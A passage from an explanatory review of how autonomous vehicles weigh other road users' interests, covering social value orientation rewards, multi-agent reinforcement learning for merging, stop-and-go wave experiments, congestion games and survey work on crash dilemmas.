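*SocialDriveGen* objects that a single angle confuses a selfish driver, who cares about herself and not about others, with a reckless one, who cares about neither. It therefore adds a second setting, λ, which is the weight on safety, comfort and orderly driving as a whole, compared with the driver's immediate goal:

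$$R=\lambda\big(\cos\varphi\,R_{own}+\sin\varphi\,R_{others}\big)+R_{goal}$$

Suppose a lane change gives a driver 5 points for progress toward her goal but carries a 6-point penalty for risk and discomfort. A selfish driver who weights the penalty by λ = 1 stays in her lane, because 5 − 6 = −1, while a reckless driver with λ = 0.3 changes lanes, because 5 − 0.3 × 6 = 3.2. Both have an angle of 0 degrees, so we can't distinguish them by angle alone.

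The objection is correct about the angle, but it applies less to models that also let the driver's own reward vary. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combines an SVO term with separate weights on each driver's personal objectives. Its model can therefore represent a reckless driver as someone with unusual priorities of her own. However, the car must estimate more quantities from the same few seconds of motion, and different combinations may fit that motion equally well.

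The results in *SocialDriveGen* suggest that λ and the angle have different effects, though the evidence is limited. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.3 raised the goal reward from 0.37 to 0.69. Changing the angle from 0 to 45 degrees (prosocial) reduced the share of scenarios with a close encounter from 67.27% to 63.64%, and changing it to −45 degrees (competitive) raised the share to 72.73%. All the published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 55. If there were 55 scenarios, two fewer had a close encounter at 45 degrees than at 0, and three more did at −45. The paths were also generated, so the results cannot show whether real drivers differ in the same two ways.

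The prosocial setting raised the goal reward too, from 0.37 to 0.48. Part of the reason may be that at 45 degrees the weight on the driver's own safety and comfort falls from 1 to 0.71, while the weight on her goal stays at 1. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the competitive setting lowers the weight on her own safety and comfort by the same amount, but the goal reward fell to 0.31.

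*SocialDriveGen* also objects that it is unrealistic to assume drivers care about another driver's entire reward, because they cannot see each other's goals. It limits their concern to things they can infer, such as the other person's safety and comfort. This is a sensible description of people up to a point, but drivers can infer some goals, as when one lets in a car with its indicator on. The paper also counts keeping up one's speed among the things that others can care about, so the reward still partly accounts for delay.

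The objection has less force when it is applied to choosing the car's own weights. A car can't detect whether the driver behind is out for a Sunday drive or about to miss a train, but it can allow for both. Leaving her goal out for that reason would assign no value to her catching the train. If delaying her means a loss of 3 points in nine cases out of ten and 30 points in the tenth, the expected loss is 5.7 points.

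## What happens when many learning vehicles are rewarded for each other's progress?

A car that slows down to let another driver merge often cannot make room alone, because a third car may move into the space first. Several automated vehicles could open and hold a gap together, and researchers have tried to teach them to do this with multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several policies at once in a shared environment. Each vehicle's reward includes a share of the others' progress, usually weighted by a social value orientation (SVO) angle.

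### Why it is harder to train several vehicles

Crosato's car learned beside a simulated pedestrian who followed a fixed rule. When several cars learn at once, each car's surroundings change as the others improve. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, express the problem as

$$\Pr(s'\mid s,a,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)\neq\Pr(s'\mid s,a,\pi_1',\dots,\pi_n')$$

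where s is the state of the road, a is one car's action, s' is the state that follows, and the π terms are the cars' policies before and after some learning. The same action in the same traffic can lead to a different result a few thousand drives later.

Suppose a merge succeeds only if car A slows down and car B moves up. Each car gets 10 points if the merge succeeds, and A loses 2 points whenever it slows. Early in training, B moves up by accident one time in ten, so slowing gives A an average of 10 × 0.1 − 2 = −1 point, and A learns not to slow. If B moved up eight times in ten, slowing would give A an average of 6 points. But B has little reason to learn to move up while A keeps its speed, so the two cars can fail to learn to merge.

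A shared reward also makes it hard to tell which cars earned it, a difficulty known as the credit-assignment problem. If four cars each receive 10 points when a vehicle merges, cars C and D get their points even if they only stayed in their lanes while A and B made room. Training then reinforces whatever C and D were doing. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) warn in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* that simply maximising a group's total reward can produce a "lazy agent", which leaves the work to the others.

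One remedy is to credit each car with the difference that its own action made:

$$D_i=G(a_i,a_{others})-G(a_i^{alt},a_{others})$$

Here G is the value of the outcome to the group, and a_i^alt is what car i might have done instead. If the merge would have failed had A kept its speed, A's credit is 10 points. D's credit is zero, because the merge would have succeeded anyway. This calculation needs a baseline, as a measure of burden does. Foerster and colleagues built a training method on a similar comparison, but Toghi and colleagues point out that the method uses every car's action and the full state of the road during training. The cars in Toghi and colleagues' work learn from what they and their automated neighbours can observe.

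Even perfect credit assignment would not make ego-centric cars cooperate, because car A loses 2 points by making room and gains nothing when another car merges. But A will also need to merge at some point. If being let in is worth 10 points, a car that makes room once and is let in once gains 8 points, while a car that is let in once and never makes room gains 10. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly, but if all do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Sharing rewards removes the incentive to act selfishly, because the other car's 10 points then count towards A's reward.

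### Four automated cars on a crowded motorway

Toghi and colleagues simulated a motorway with four automated vehicles and 20 human drivers. One vehicle, either automated or human-driven, tries to join from a slip road. The automated vehicles share their observations but not their planned actions. Each repeatedly chooses one of five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on.

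Tidied up slightly, the reward for automated vehicle i is

$$R_i=\cos\varphi\,r_i+\sin\varphi\Big[\sin\theta\sum_j\big(r_j^{AV}+r_j^{M}\big)+\cos\theta\sum_k\big(r_k^{HV}+r_k^{M}\big)\Big]$$

The vehicle's own reward, r_i, covers distance, speed and smoothness. The sums are over the other automated vehicles (AV) and the human drivers (HV), and r^M is a bonus of 0.5 for a successful merge. The angle φ sets the weight on others, and θ divides that weight between the two groups. When θ is 90 degrees, only other automated vehicles count, and at 45 degrees both groups count equally.

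Nearby drivers also count for more than distant ones:

$$r_k^{HV}=\frac{u_k}{\eta\,d_k^{\psi}}$$

where u_k is a driver's utility, such as her speed, d_k is her distance from the automated vehicle, and η and ψ are constants. If ψ were 1, a driver 20 metres away would count five times as much as one 100 metres away. This gives a rough answer to the credit problem, since a car is more likely to have affected somebody close to it. But it discounts drivers far behind, who can lose more speed than the car directly behind does.

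The cars learn by Q-learning. They estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward they can expect after taking action a in state s, and correct the estimate after each step:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ, here 0.95, makes later rewards count for less. A neural network produces the estimates. Only one car learns at a time, to keep its surroundings steady. The others keep their old policy for a few updates, then receive a copy of the new one. Most of each drive is ordinary cruising, so training also emphasises the moments that matter for the merge.

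### What the altruistic cars achieved

When a simulated human was merging, the result depended heavily on how many of the automated vehicles had the altruistic reward.

| Vehicles with the altruistic reward | Failed merges | Runs with a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All four | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

Most merges also failed when all four automated vehicles were selfish, and when their rewards counted other automated vehicles but not humans. When the merging vehicle was also automated and more prone to take risks, more than a third of its attempts to merge among selfish vehicles still failed.

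In one successful merge, the automated car nearest the slip road slowed down, then moved left to open a space. After the human driver had joined, the automated car came up behind a slower driver and moved back to the right. The other automated cars had sped up to make room, even though this lowered their own reward. No one had programmed this sequence, and the cars had no explicit model of how people drive.

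Only the altruistic cars received the bonus for a successful merge, which makes the comparison with selfish cars less informative. Toghi and colleagues say that this bonus has roughly ten times the influence of the other reward terms. The experiment shows that cars can learn to cooperate on a task they are rewarded for, which is an achievement given the training problems. Training the cars again without the bonus would test whether a general concern for other drivers' speed is enough, which this experiment leaves open.

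The researchers also designed the scene so that no car could make room alone, which helps to explain the 74.4% failure rate with one altruist. Their simulated drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) with a time gap of 0.5 seconds and a standstill distance of 1 metre. At 25 m/s, their desired gap is 1 + 0.5 × 25 = 13.5 metres, about half that of Kesting's "aggressive" driver. A five-metre car merging into that gap would leave 8.5 metres to split between front and back.

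These drivers also won't slow down for someone on the slip road, because the IDM responds only to the vehicle ahead in the same lane. Toghi and colleagues based the drivers' politeness on experiments on real people's social preferences, but it affects only the drivers' lane changes. The merging vehicle cannot stop, so it hits a barrier if it finds no gap. Real drivers can slow down to let someone in, so failure rates on a real slip road could be far lower, and the advantage of altruistic cars could be smaller.

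The car that slows down to open the gap also delays the people behind it. Toghi and colleagues checked for this and found that both human-driven and automated vehicles travelled further on average when the automated ones were altruistic. That is good evidence that the group gained in this simulation, but average distance, like average delay, can hide losses to individual drivers.

A reward can take such inequality into account. Wei and colleagues combine concern for others with a preference for equal outcomes:

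$$u=\big(\alpha\,r_{self}^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)\,r_{other}^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted average, and lower values of ρ favour equality. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −1, rewards of 4 and 16 score 6.4, while rewards of 9 and 9 score 9, even though their total is smaller. In two grid-world games about shared resources, players trained this way collected more in total and divided it more equally than those trained by the comparison methods. The games did not involve driving, but the same formula could account for the delay to the few drivers stuck behind the car that makes room.

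### The search for the best angle

Toghi and colleagues trained cars at many angles between 0 and 90 degrees and chose the one that minimised

$$\tfrac12 f_{crash}(\varphi)+\tfrac12 f_{failed}(\varphi)$$

where the two terms are the percentages of runs with a crash and with a failed merge. Neither extreme did best. The results appear in a chart, and the paper does not state the best angle as a number.

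A failed merge ends at the barrier, so the two percentages largely measure the same events, as the 12.8% and 12.2% in the table suggest. Neither includes delay to other drivers, so the best angle is roughly the one that gets the most vehicles off this slip road. The researchers then compared altruistic cars with selfish ones in the same scene, where the altruistic cars had the advantage of a weight tuned for the test.

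As with any SVO angle, the best value also depends on the scale of the rewards, so a larger bonus would change it.

*Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by much of the same team, repeats the claim that neither extreme is best. But its experiments compare only selfish cars (0 degrees) with cars set to an angle already tuned by the earlier method.

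### Driving among unfamiliar people

The follow-up is more useful for judging how well the cars cope with drivers unlike those they trained with. Valiente and colleagues simulated four automated vehicles and 18 human drivers, with a human driver trying either to join or leave the motorway. They created three types of driver by changing the settings of the IDM and the MOBIL lane-change rule. The last row of the table gives the gap each type would want at a steady 25 m/s.

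| Setting | Aggressive | Moderate | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness factor | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Hardest braking a lane change may impose | 12 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Time gap | 0.5 s | 1 s | 3 s |
| Standstill distance | 1 m | 2 m | 6 m |
| Gap wanted at 25 m/s | 13.5 m | 27 m | 81 m |

They trained cars with each type and with an equal mix of all three, then tested them in every combination. The score for each test was an error that gave safety twice the weight of distance:

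$$A=\tfrac23\,C+\tfrac13\cdot100\left(1-\frac{D}{D_{max}}\right)$$

C is the percentage of runs with a crash, D is the distance travelled and D_max is the greatest distance for that situation. A crash rate of 6% and a 10% loss of distance would give an error of about 7.3.

Cars did best among the type of driver they had trained with. They did worst when they had trained among conservative drivers and then met aggressive ones. Valiente and colleagues think these cars had learned to rely on people giving way. A car trained alone can develop the same weakness if the simulated drivers around it always brake. Training with moderate drivers or with the mix gave the best results overall.

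Gap size may explain part of this result more simply. A conservative driver wants a gap of 81 metres, so a merging vehicle may fit in without anyone giving way, and the automated vehicles have little chance to learn how to make room. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving the conservative drivers short gaps but a strong tendency to slow for others.

The advantage of altruistic vehicles over selfish ones also grew as the human drivers became more aggressive. Both kinds of automated vehicle had a safety filter, which replaces an action if it would leave too short a time to collision, so the filter alone cannot explain the larger gain. The result fits the idea that help matters most when people leave little room. But every simulated person obeys the same two formulas, so an "unfamiliar" driver is one with different settings, not one who is distracted or closes a gap out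 of annoyance.

The book chapter *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022) appears to describe the same experiments, so it does not provide independent support. It adds that one decision takes about 33 milliseconds on a computer small enough to fit in a car. Computing time is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to using such a policy.

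### Letting training choose the weight

Tuning an angle by hand means training a new set of cars for each value tried. In 2021, Peng and colleagues proposed coordinated policy optimisation, which adjusts the weight during training. They designed it to simulate traffic in which every vehicle learns, in places such as roundabouts, junctions, tollgates and car parks.

Each vehicle has a neighbourhood reward, the average reward of the vehicles within a set distance:

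$$r_i^{N}=\frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i} r_j$$

where N_i is the set of neighbours. A coordination factor, which is an angle like φ, sets the balance between this average and the vehicle's own reward. Training then works on two levels. The vehicles improve their driving for the current range of angles, and the algorithm shifts that range in whichever direction raises the total reward of all the vehicles.

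The neighbourhood reward reduces the credit problem, because a vehicle is no longer rewarded for a success on the far side of the junction. But it also leaves out anyone beyond the set distance, even if there is a long queue there. Averaging also makes one driver's loss count for less when the neighbours are unaffected, as described earlier.

A learned factor is the weight on other vehicles' rewards that makes a group of learning vehicles score well together. It may not suit mixed traffic, where human drivers have not learned alongside the cars. A higher total reward also does not establish how much delay one person should accept to save others time.

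### Three angles on a slip road

Poots (2024), in *RACE-SM*, gives actual results for different angles, although only one vehicle learns and the problem of coordination does not arise. A simulated car joins a two-lane motorway from a slip road with a 200-metre merging lane. Some drivers in the nearest lane cooperate and others do not. In the merging area, the car's own reward and the reward for its neighbours are

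$$U_{own}=\tfrac{1}{13}v+\tfrac{4}{13}\min(v_L-v,\,0)$$

$$U_{others}=\tfrac{15}{389}G-\tfrac{6}{13}c+\tfrac{8}{13}\min(v-v_F,\,0)$$

where v is the car's speed, v_L and v_F are the speeds of the vehicles ahead and behind in the motorway lane, G is the size of the gap, and c is the car's distance from its centre. The distance c counts as zero when there is plenty of room on both sides. A crash costs 20 points.

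Poots trained the car at three angles and tested each version in 100 merges.

| Result | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Merges with hard braking by anyone | 9% | 2% | 7% |
| Average speed when merging | 21.4 m/s | 24.1 m/s | 24.7 m/s |
| Under 10 s to collision with the vehicle ahead | 0% | 3% | 9% |
| Under 10 s to collision with the vehicle behind | 5% | 0% | 0% |
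| Poorly centred in the gap | 19% | 6% | 36% |

The selfish car merged at the lowest speed, into traffic travelling at about 26 m/s, and sometimes caused the driver behind to close in on it. The more considerate versions merged faster because the reward for others penalises the car for being slower than the vehicle behind. Chang's simulated drivers also showed consideration at merges by accelerating.

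At 90 degrees the reward no longer encouraged the car to match the speed of the vehicle ahead, and in four of its seven conflicts the car had to brake hard. Hard braking just after a merge is also bad for the driver behind, but the reward for others does not include it. Part of the problem may therefore be that the reward omits some of what other people need, rather than that the car is too altruistic.

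With only 100 merges per angle, the difference between two and seven conflicts could easily be due to chance, and zero collisions is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The 45-degree version also had no collisions in lighter or heavier traffic, with hard braking in 2% of merges in lighter traffic and 5% in heavier traffic.

The equal weighting at 45 degrees is uneven in practice because the penalties are large relative to the reward for speed. With speeds in metres per second and distances in metres, being one metre further from the centre of a tight gap lowers the car's reward as much as travelling 6 m/s faster raises it. Being 1 m/s slower than the driver behind lowers it as much as travelling 8 m/s faster raises it. If Poots had chosen smaller penalties, the best of the three angles might have been different.

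### Trading places at a junction

At a junction, a central manager can avoid the credit problem by recording which vehicle gives way to which. *Semi-Cooperative Planning in Mixed Human-Autonomous Environments* (Buckman, 2023) applies social value orientation (SVO) to such a system in traffic that includes human drivers. Vehicles reserve space in the junction in order of arrival, and pairs of vehicles can then swap reservations according to their SVO angles.

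Suppose a swap would delay the first vehicle by 2 seconds and save the second 5 seconds, and each accepts only if its own weighted total rises. The first vehicle accepts when

$$-2\cos\varphi+5\sin\varphi>0,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad\varphi>22^\circ$$

The second vehicle accepts when 5 cos φ − 2 sin φ is positive, which means φ is below 68 degrees. An extremely altruistic second vehicle would refuse, because it would give the other's 2-second loss more weight than its own 5-second gain, even though the swap saves 3 seconds overall.

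With this approach, the vehicles do not have to learn together, and it is clear from each swap which vehicle lost time and which gained it. However, the approach needs a manager that can communicate with the vehicles and knows or assumes their angles. Human drivers make this harder because they may not follow a reservation exactly.

Buckman also tested junction managers in the MiniCity, a one-tenth-scale town with small automated vehicles that carry real sensors. People could drive in it remotely, and the researchers used these drivers' preferences to help design a system that shares control with the driver at junctions. Physical vehicles introduce sensing and steering errors that a simple traffic simulator leaves out. But people driving a model car don't need to be anywhere on time, so their willingness to give up a turn may not carry over to a real commute.

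## Does considerate driving improve traffic as a whole?

When two vehicles swap places at a junction, it is easy to check whether one gains more than the other loses. But many favours on the road also affect people further back, and the reward may not include them.

Suppose an automated car leads a stream of ten cars along a main road and stops to let a driver out of a side street. She would otherwise have waited 15 seconds for the stream to pass. The automated car and the nine drivers behind it each lose 3 seconds.

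| Who is affected | Seconds gained or lost |
|---|---|
| Driver from the side street | +15 |
| Automated car | −3 |
| Nine drivers behind it | −27 |
| Total | −15 |

A car with a social value orientation (SVO) angle of 45 degrees that counts only itself and the waiting driver will stop, because stopping saves her 15 seconds and delays the car by only 3. If it counted everyone equally, it would drive on, because stopping would cause 30 seconds of delay in total. But if no gap followed the stream and she would otherwise have waited two minutes, stopping would save 90 seconds overall.

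Being considerate to the nearest driver more often helps traffic as a whole when cars are following one another in a lane. A driver who does not have to brake gives the driver behind less reason to brake, so smooth driving can spread backwards along the line.

### Stop-and-go waves and one steady car

Rough driving also spreads to the cars behind, and in dense traffic it can build into a stop-and-go wave, the kind of travelling jam that Kesting and colleagues simulated. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested whether one car could stop such a wave among real drivers.

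Researchers put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track, 260 metres round. They told the drivers to close any gap that opened, so that nobody would smooth the traffic on purpose. Once a stop-and-go wave had formed, one car began aiming to hold the average speed of the traffic, letting a gap open when the car ahead sped up and letting it shrink when the car ahead slowed. It covered the same distance in the same time with less braking, which gave the driver behind a steadier car to follow.

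In experiment A, an observer chose the target speed and software held it whenever the gap was long enough. The software compared the gap with three thresholds of the form

$$\Delta x_k=\Delta x_k^0+\frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2d_k}$$

where Δv is the closing speed, Δx_k^0 is the threshold when the gap is not closing, and d_k is a rate of braking. If the car was closing at 3 m/s, the software began to slow it at 15 metres and ordered a stop at 7.5 metres. In experiment B, a trained human driver held the target speed by watching the speedometer. In experiment C, the software set its own target, the car's average speed over the last 38 seconds, and went up to 1 m/s faster when the gap grew long.

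The table compares the first period with a wave to the best period under control.

| Measure | A: software, target set by observer | B: trained driver | C: software, own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Strong braking (events per vehicle-km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Throughput (vehicles per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

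The results for fuel and braking are convincing, even allowing for the choice of the best period. When the trained driver in experiment B resumed ordinary driving, the wave returned, and fuel use and braking rose almost to their old levels.

The evidence on throughput is weaker. Throughput rose by 14.1% in A and 9.8% in B but fell by 2.5% in C. The highest throughput in A, 2,133 vehicles per hour, came after the observers had switched the software off. In B, throughput after the wave returned was 1,908 vehicles per hour, higher than before the trained driver intervened. Some of the increase in A and B may therefore have had another cause, such as drivers getting used to the track.

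The target speed also mattered. At 6.5 m/s in experiment A, throughput was slightly lower than with the wave. At 8 m/s, the car was faster than the traffic around it, and a wave formed again.

None of these methods measures anyone else's delay or fuel. The steady car itself saves fuel, so an ego-centric reward with a large enough penalty for braking might produce much the same driving. On a motorway, however, other drivers can move into the gap the steady car leaves. Stern and colleagues identify this as the main difficulty with several lanes, because lane changes into large gaps may start new waves.

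### A hundred cars on an open motorway

In November 2022, researchers put 100 automated vehicles into ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 in Nashville, Tennessee. The highway carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day and has stop-and-go traffic every rush hour. The vehicles used several control algorithms intended to reduce the variation in speed. The researchers expected smoother traffic to be safer and use less fuel. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a survey, calls it the largest experiment of its kind on an open highway up to that time.

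*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that a single car in the test, using a controller based on a traffic model, dissipated a stop-and-go wave. This suggests that the method can work among lorries and drivers who are free to change lanes. But a result from one car and one wave does not establish how much time or fuel the 100 cars saved everyone on the road.

That larger effect is hard to measure, because traffic differs from day to day and waves can fade on their own. The controlled cars probably also made up a smaller share of traffic than on the track, where one car in 21, or about 5%, was controlled. If 100 controlled cars passed a point in one hour on a road carrying 6,000 vehicles an hour, they would make up about 1.7% of the traffic.

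### Adding the driver behind to the reward

Other researchers have added the driver behind to the reward explicitly. Wang (2024), in *Socially Compliant Control of Autonomous Vehicles with Application to Eco-Driving*, uses an SVO angle to weigh an automated car's payoff against that of the vehicle directly behind. The car's own payoff is

$$U_{AV}=-\int \tfrac12\,a(t)^2\,dt$$

where a is its acceleration, because hard acceleration wastes fuel.

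On its own, that payoff can reward a car for delaying the drivers behind it. A car that pulls away from a traffic light at 2 m/s² for five seconds scores −10, while one that takes ten seconds at 1 m/s² scores −5. Both reach 10 m/s, but the gentler car is then 25 metres further back, so everyone stuck behind it loses about 2.5 seconds.

In *Learn2Drive*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network with a similar reward. They report that, in simulation, the vehicles affected by the automated car went at least 38.39% faster on average when it prioritized collective traffic flow than when it prioritized saving its own energy. Some of this gain may come from removing a delay that the energy-saving setting had caused. The result does not show that traffic would move 38% faster than it would behind a human driver.

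### Choosing a road

A car can also affect others through its choice of route. Suppose everyone can choose between two roads. The first takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it, and the second always takes one hour. Selfish drivers all take the first, because it is never slower, so everyone spends one hour. The average time is

$$x\cdot x+(1-x)\cdot 1$$

which is lowest when half the drivers take each road. The average is then 0.75 hours.

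Selfish drivers miss this because each ignores part of the marginal social cost, which is the total time that one more driver adds. On the first road this is

$$\frac{d}{dx}(x\cdot x)=x+x$$

The first x is the driver's own time and the second is the delay to everyone else. If drivers weight that delay by β, the two roads are equally attractive when x + βx = 1.

| Weight β on delay to others | Share on the first road | Average time |
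|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 h |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.78 h |
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 h |

Counting others at half weight therefore brings almost nine-tenths of the possible gain. A toll equal to the delay each driver causes would have the same effect as a weight of 1. But only the people on the first road save time, since those who take the second still spend an hour.

In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) added a similar term to the reward of simulated cars that learn their routes by trial and error. To find a car's effect on others, they ran the simulation again without that car and compared everyone else's travel times. With ten automated cars, this takes ten extra runs for every combination of routes.

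In the first test, 22 drivers chose between a shorter road with a give-way sign and a slightly longer one with priority. Ten of them then switched to automated cars. With one learning method, the social term cut the average time from 64.1 to 59.2 seconds for the automated cars and from 70.3 to 51.7 seconds for the human drivers. However, the shorter road was the best choice both for each driver and for the group, so the social term helped the software learn a choice that was also best for its own car. The test did not cover cases where individual and group interests conflict.

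The second test used the road network of Saint-Arnoult, where individual and collective interests do conflict, with ten automated cars among 111 travellers. Total travel time fell from 27,493.9 to 27,488.8 seconds when the reward counted everyone, a saving of about 0.05 seconds per traveller. The automated cars together saved about 7 seconds, almost all of it in one car, so the other 101 travellers together lost about 2 seconds. Psarou and colleagues present this as an improvement for the whole system, but the drop in total travel time is not evidence of one because it is smaller than the variation between runs under selfish rewards.

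The design of the social term may also matter, because it passes each person's delay through a function that levels off at 1. A 20-second delay to one driver scores 1, while 1.5-second delays to two drivers score about 1.8 in total. A car could therefore choose to delay one driver for a long time rather than two drivers briefly.

### When other drivers use up the benefit

In the two-road example, even a few altruistic cars help, because every selfish driver is already on the first road and none can move there to fill the space they leave. If the second road instead takes 0.8 hours, selfish drivers split 80 to 20, and both roads take 0.8 hours. When automated cars make up 10% of traffic and all take the second road, selfish drivers move from it to the first until the split is 80 to 20 again, so the average time does not change. It starts to fall only when automated cars exceed 20% of traffic,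 and reaches its minimum of 0.64 hours at 60%.

Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, found the same pattern at a motorway bottleneck where an entrance and an exit lie close together. Drivers going straight on in the lane nearest the ramps can stay among the merging cars or move to the next lane. In the cases they study, too many selfish drivers move over. Altruistic automated cars stay in the lane, but at first, for each one that stays, another selfish driver moves over instead.

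In their numerical example, total delay began to fall when altruistic cars made up about 60% of the through traffic in that lane, and reached its minimum near 70%. The first figure corresponds to the share of drivers who would stay in the lane if everyone were selfish, and the second to the share who should stay to minimize total delay. Between the two, the automated cars' own delay rose significantly, so their passengers lost time while total delay fell. In a second example with several types of driver and automated car, total delay began to fall near 75%. The merging simulations by Toghi and colleagues also showed little benefit from a single altruistic car, in that case because one car could not make enough room.

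The researchers fitted the model behind these thresholds to simulated traffic. They say it suits smoothly flowing traffic better than queues, which is a serious limitation for a study of bottlenecks. The word "altruistic" can mislead, because in this model and in much of the routing literature it means counting everyone's time equally, including one's own. That corresponds to 45 degrees in the SVO formula described earlier, though Wang and colleagues measure their angle differently and call it 90 degrees.

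### Moving people aside to fit more cars on the road

Some designs inconvenience other drivers to improve traffic as a whole. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, automated cars try to form platoons, in which they can follow each other closely. If a human driver is in the way, an automated car pulls in front of her and slows down until she changes lane.

The possible gain is simple to calculate. Suppose cars are 4 metres long and leave gaps of 30 metres, except that an automated car leaves only 11 metres behind another automated car. If half the cars are automated and arrive in random order, each car takes up an average of

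$$34-0.5^2\times19=29.25\text{ metres}$$

because only a quarter of the gaps are short. If all the automated cars drive together, half the gaps are short and the average falls to 34 − 0.5 × 19 = 24.5 metres. The road then holds about 19% more cars. With these distances, the most that reordering can add is about 20%.

According to the paper, a 20% increase in capacity could halve the delay on a congested road. Under the formula it uses, a journey that takes ten minutes on an empty road takes 11.5 minutes when traffic is at the road's practical capacity, and about 10.7 minutes after the increase. Every driver saves about 47 seconds, so someone who lost five seconds while changing lane could still save time overall. On a quiet road, where capacity is not the problem, the same driver would lose five seconds without saving any time elsewhere.

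The simulation had 20 cars, and its human drivers were simulated too. The researchers measured how many cars would fit on the road, but not how much time the displaced drivers lost or how many others had to brake when those drivers changed lanes. Reserving a lane for automated cars could achieve much of the same sorting without anyone braking in front of a human driver, although it would waste space if there were too few automated cars to fill it.

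### When partial altruism makes congestion worse

Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that altruism can make congestion worse. An example with three roads shows how. Ten automated delivery vans can use road A or road B. Sixty drivers have to use A, and another 100 can choose between B and C. Road B takes 19 minutes plus 0.1 minutes for each vehicle on it, and road C takes 11 minutes plus 0.1 minutes for each vehicle. While the vans are on A, ten of the 100 drivers use B and 90 use C, and all three roads take 20 minutes.

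If the ten vans left A, the 60 drivers still on it would each save half a minute, or 30 minutes in total. If nobody else changed route, B would take 21 minutes, so its ten drivers and the vans would lose 20 minutes in total. Altruistic vans therefore move to B. But five of B's drivers then switch to C and slow it down, until B and C both take 20.5 minutes.

| Group | Vans on A | Vans on B |
|---|---|---|
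| 60 drivers on A | 20 min each | 19.5 min each |
| 100 drivers on B or C | 20 min each | 20.5 min each |
| 10 vans | 20 min each | 20.5 min each |
| Total | 3,400 min | 3,425 min |

Selfish vans would have stayed on A, and the total would have been 25 minutes lower.

Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, calculated how bad mixtures of altruistic and selfish traffic can get. He studied series-parallel networks, which are built by joining roads end to end or side by side, where each extra car adds at least as much delay as the one before. The possible harm is greatest when half the traffic is altruistic, and disappears as the altruistic share approaches none or all. It is also greater when delays rise more steeply with traffic. These results describe the worst case across networks of this kind, not what to expect in a typical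 city.

Other results are more favourable. When each driver simply picks one of several roads and delays rise in proportion to traffic, *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) proves that total delay is at most

$$\frac{4-2\alpha}{3-\alpha}$$

times the optimum, where α is the share of altruists. This limit falls from 1.33 with no altruists to 1.2 when half the drivers are altruistic and 1 when all are.

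The title of *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) seems to contradict Brown, though both can be right if the improvement depends on further conditions. The paper cites a proof that altruism cannot worsen congestion on certain simple networks where delay rises in a straight line with traffic. Delays also rise this way in the van example, but the drivers there do not all have the same roads to choose from. Altruists can also affect whether traffic settles into a stable pattern, according to *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008).

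The vans' plan failed because it didn't account for other drivers changing route. A fleet that predicted the switch to C would have stayed on A. The centrally controlled cars in Wang and colleagues' model can predict such changes, so they never make total delay worse than it would be in selfish traffic. A real fleet would have to predict how thousands of people change their routes over days or weeks, which is harder than predicting whether the next driver will brake.

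## Should a car protect its occupants first or minimise total harm?

An automated vehicle can trade its occupants' safety, as well as their time, against other people's. In the starkest case, it can save the people outside only by killing the person inside. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked 1,928 Americans in six surveys what a car should do in that case and what kind of car they would buy. *Science* published the surveys in 2016, and much of the later debate starts from them.

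### What the six surveys found

Respondents compared a harm-minimising car, which kills as few people as possible, with a self-protective car, which saves its occupants regardless of the harm to others. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) presents language models with one of the scenarios, in which a car on a bridge comes upon 20 pedestrians. The car can swerve into the river, killing the respondent and a family member, or stay on course and kill all 20 pedestrians.

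| Survey | People | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | One passenger or ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger |
| 2 | 451 | One passenger or 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of the sacrifice to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Buying a car, with a family member on board | Median likelihood of 50 out of 100 for the self-protective car, 19 for the harm-minimising one |
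| 4 | 267 | Sharing 100 points among algorithms | A car that kills its passenger to save ten got 50 points for morality, 50 as other people's car and 33 as a purchase |
| 5 | 376 | Making the sacrifice a legal duty | Average agreement stayed below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car under such a law | Median likelihood of 59 without the law, 21 with it |

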